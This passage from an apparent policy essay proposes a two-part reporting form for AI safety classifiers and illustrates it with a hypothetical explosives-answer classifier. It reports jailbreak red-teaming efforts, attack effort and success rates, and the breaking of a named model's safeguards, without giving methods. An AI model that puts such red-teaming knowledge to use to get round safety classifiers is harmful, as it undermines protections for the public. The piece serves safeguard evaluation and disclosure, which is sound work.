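A short form could require those details. Most of its fields have precedents. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recorded each attack result with its target, judge, access and number of attempts, and each defence result with any loss of usefulness. The form's division into two parts, the rule against averaging them, and the expiry date are new here.

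The entries below describe a hypothetical classifier that blocks answers about making explosives. In the accidental part, a failure is a harmful answer that the classifier lets through.

| Accidental part | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Distortions | Typing errors, rewording, translation into 20 languages | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| Severity | Up to three typos a message; one rewording or translation | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
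| Sample | 10,000 separately written harmful requests, one random distortion each | Standard statistics |
| Failure rate | 40 of 10,000, or 0.4% (95% interval 0.29–0.54%) | Standard statistics |
| Worst group | 30 of 500 in one language, or 6% | New |
| Cost to ordinary use | Blocks 20 of 10,000 harmless answers, or 0.2% | Ulurmak and Kurban |

| Adversarial part | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One method that gets usable answers to at least eight of ten forbidden questions | Carlini and colleagues; NIST |
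| Access | Paid account, text only, no classifier scores | Carlini and colleagues; NIST |
| Knowledge | The general design, but no parameters | Carlini and colleagues; NIST |
| Effort | 12 experts, 600 hours, $20,000 of computing | UK AISI; *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| Adaptation | Testers built attacks for this classifier and revised them after each block | Carlini and colleagues |
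| Best attack found | Six of ten questions, after 85 hours | Carlini and colleagues |
| Judge | Two chemists read every answer that counted | *A Coin Flip for Safety*; Ulurmak and Kurban |
| Expiry date | Six months, or sooner if the model, the classifier or the known attacks change | New, though UK AISI recommends regular reassessment |

The seller of this classifier could truthfully advertise that it stops 99.6% of harmful answers and that 600 hours of attack produced no universal jailbreak. The form also shows that three quarters of the accidental misses were in one language, and that an attacker who persisted for two working weeks got usable answers to six of the ten questions. A buyer with many customers who speak that language should worry about the 6%, while a buyer who fears a patient attacker should look at the 85 hours.

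The two parts go out of date for different reasons. The accidental rate holds until people start using the system differently, for example after it launches in a new country. The adversarial result can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a new attack.

### Expense, unfinished work and secrecy

Adaptive testing takes little time and money when a safeguard is weak, despite its reputation for being expensive. The institute needed 10 minutes for one leading system, and FAR.AI estimated a cost of $58 for Grok 4.5. Costs rise only as the safeguard improves, and the developer can stop at any budget and report it. However, skilled testers and people qualified to check answers about chemistry are scarce. A small company that can afford neither should write "not tested" in the adversarial part. A buyer learns more from that than from a high score on old attacks, which Nasr and colleagues found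 to be a poor guide when they tested twelve defences.

Such testing is also never finished. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, and according to The Decoder the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore describes a version that OpenAI had replaced by launch. An expiry date doesn't solve this, but it stops a company from quoting an old result for a new product. Continuous bounties, like the ones for classifiers, can renew the result at intervals. For European providers, the form could also supply the evidence about attacks needed for Measure 3.3, with a date.

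Publication carries a more serious risk. The form includes the effort and result of the best attack but not the method, yet attackers can still use it to choose a model that took little effort to break. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* withholds the names of the systems, which protects them but leaves buyers unable to choose between them. FAR.AI names the models and withholds some attacks. It says that the building blocks of some of the others were already public and took about fifteen minutes to find online. If so, naming the model helps attackers less than it seems to.

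Telling the developer first and publishing after a fix would reduce the danger, provided the developer acts on the report. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that AI companies need to give outside researchers effective ways to report jailbreaks. Waiting for a fix can't work for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For those models, the adversarial part of the form is most useful before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish the parameters.
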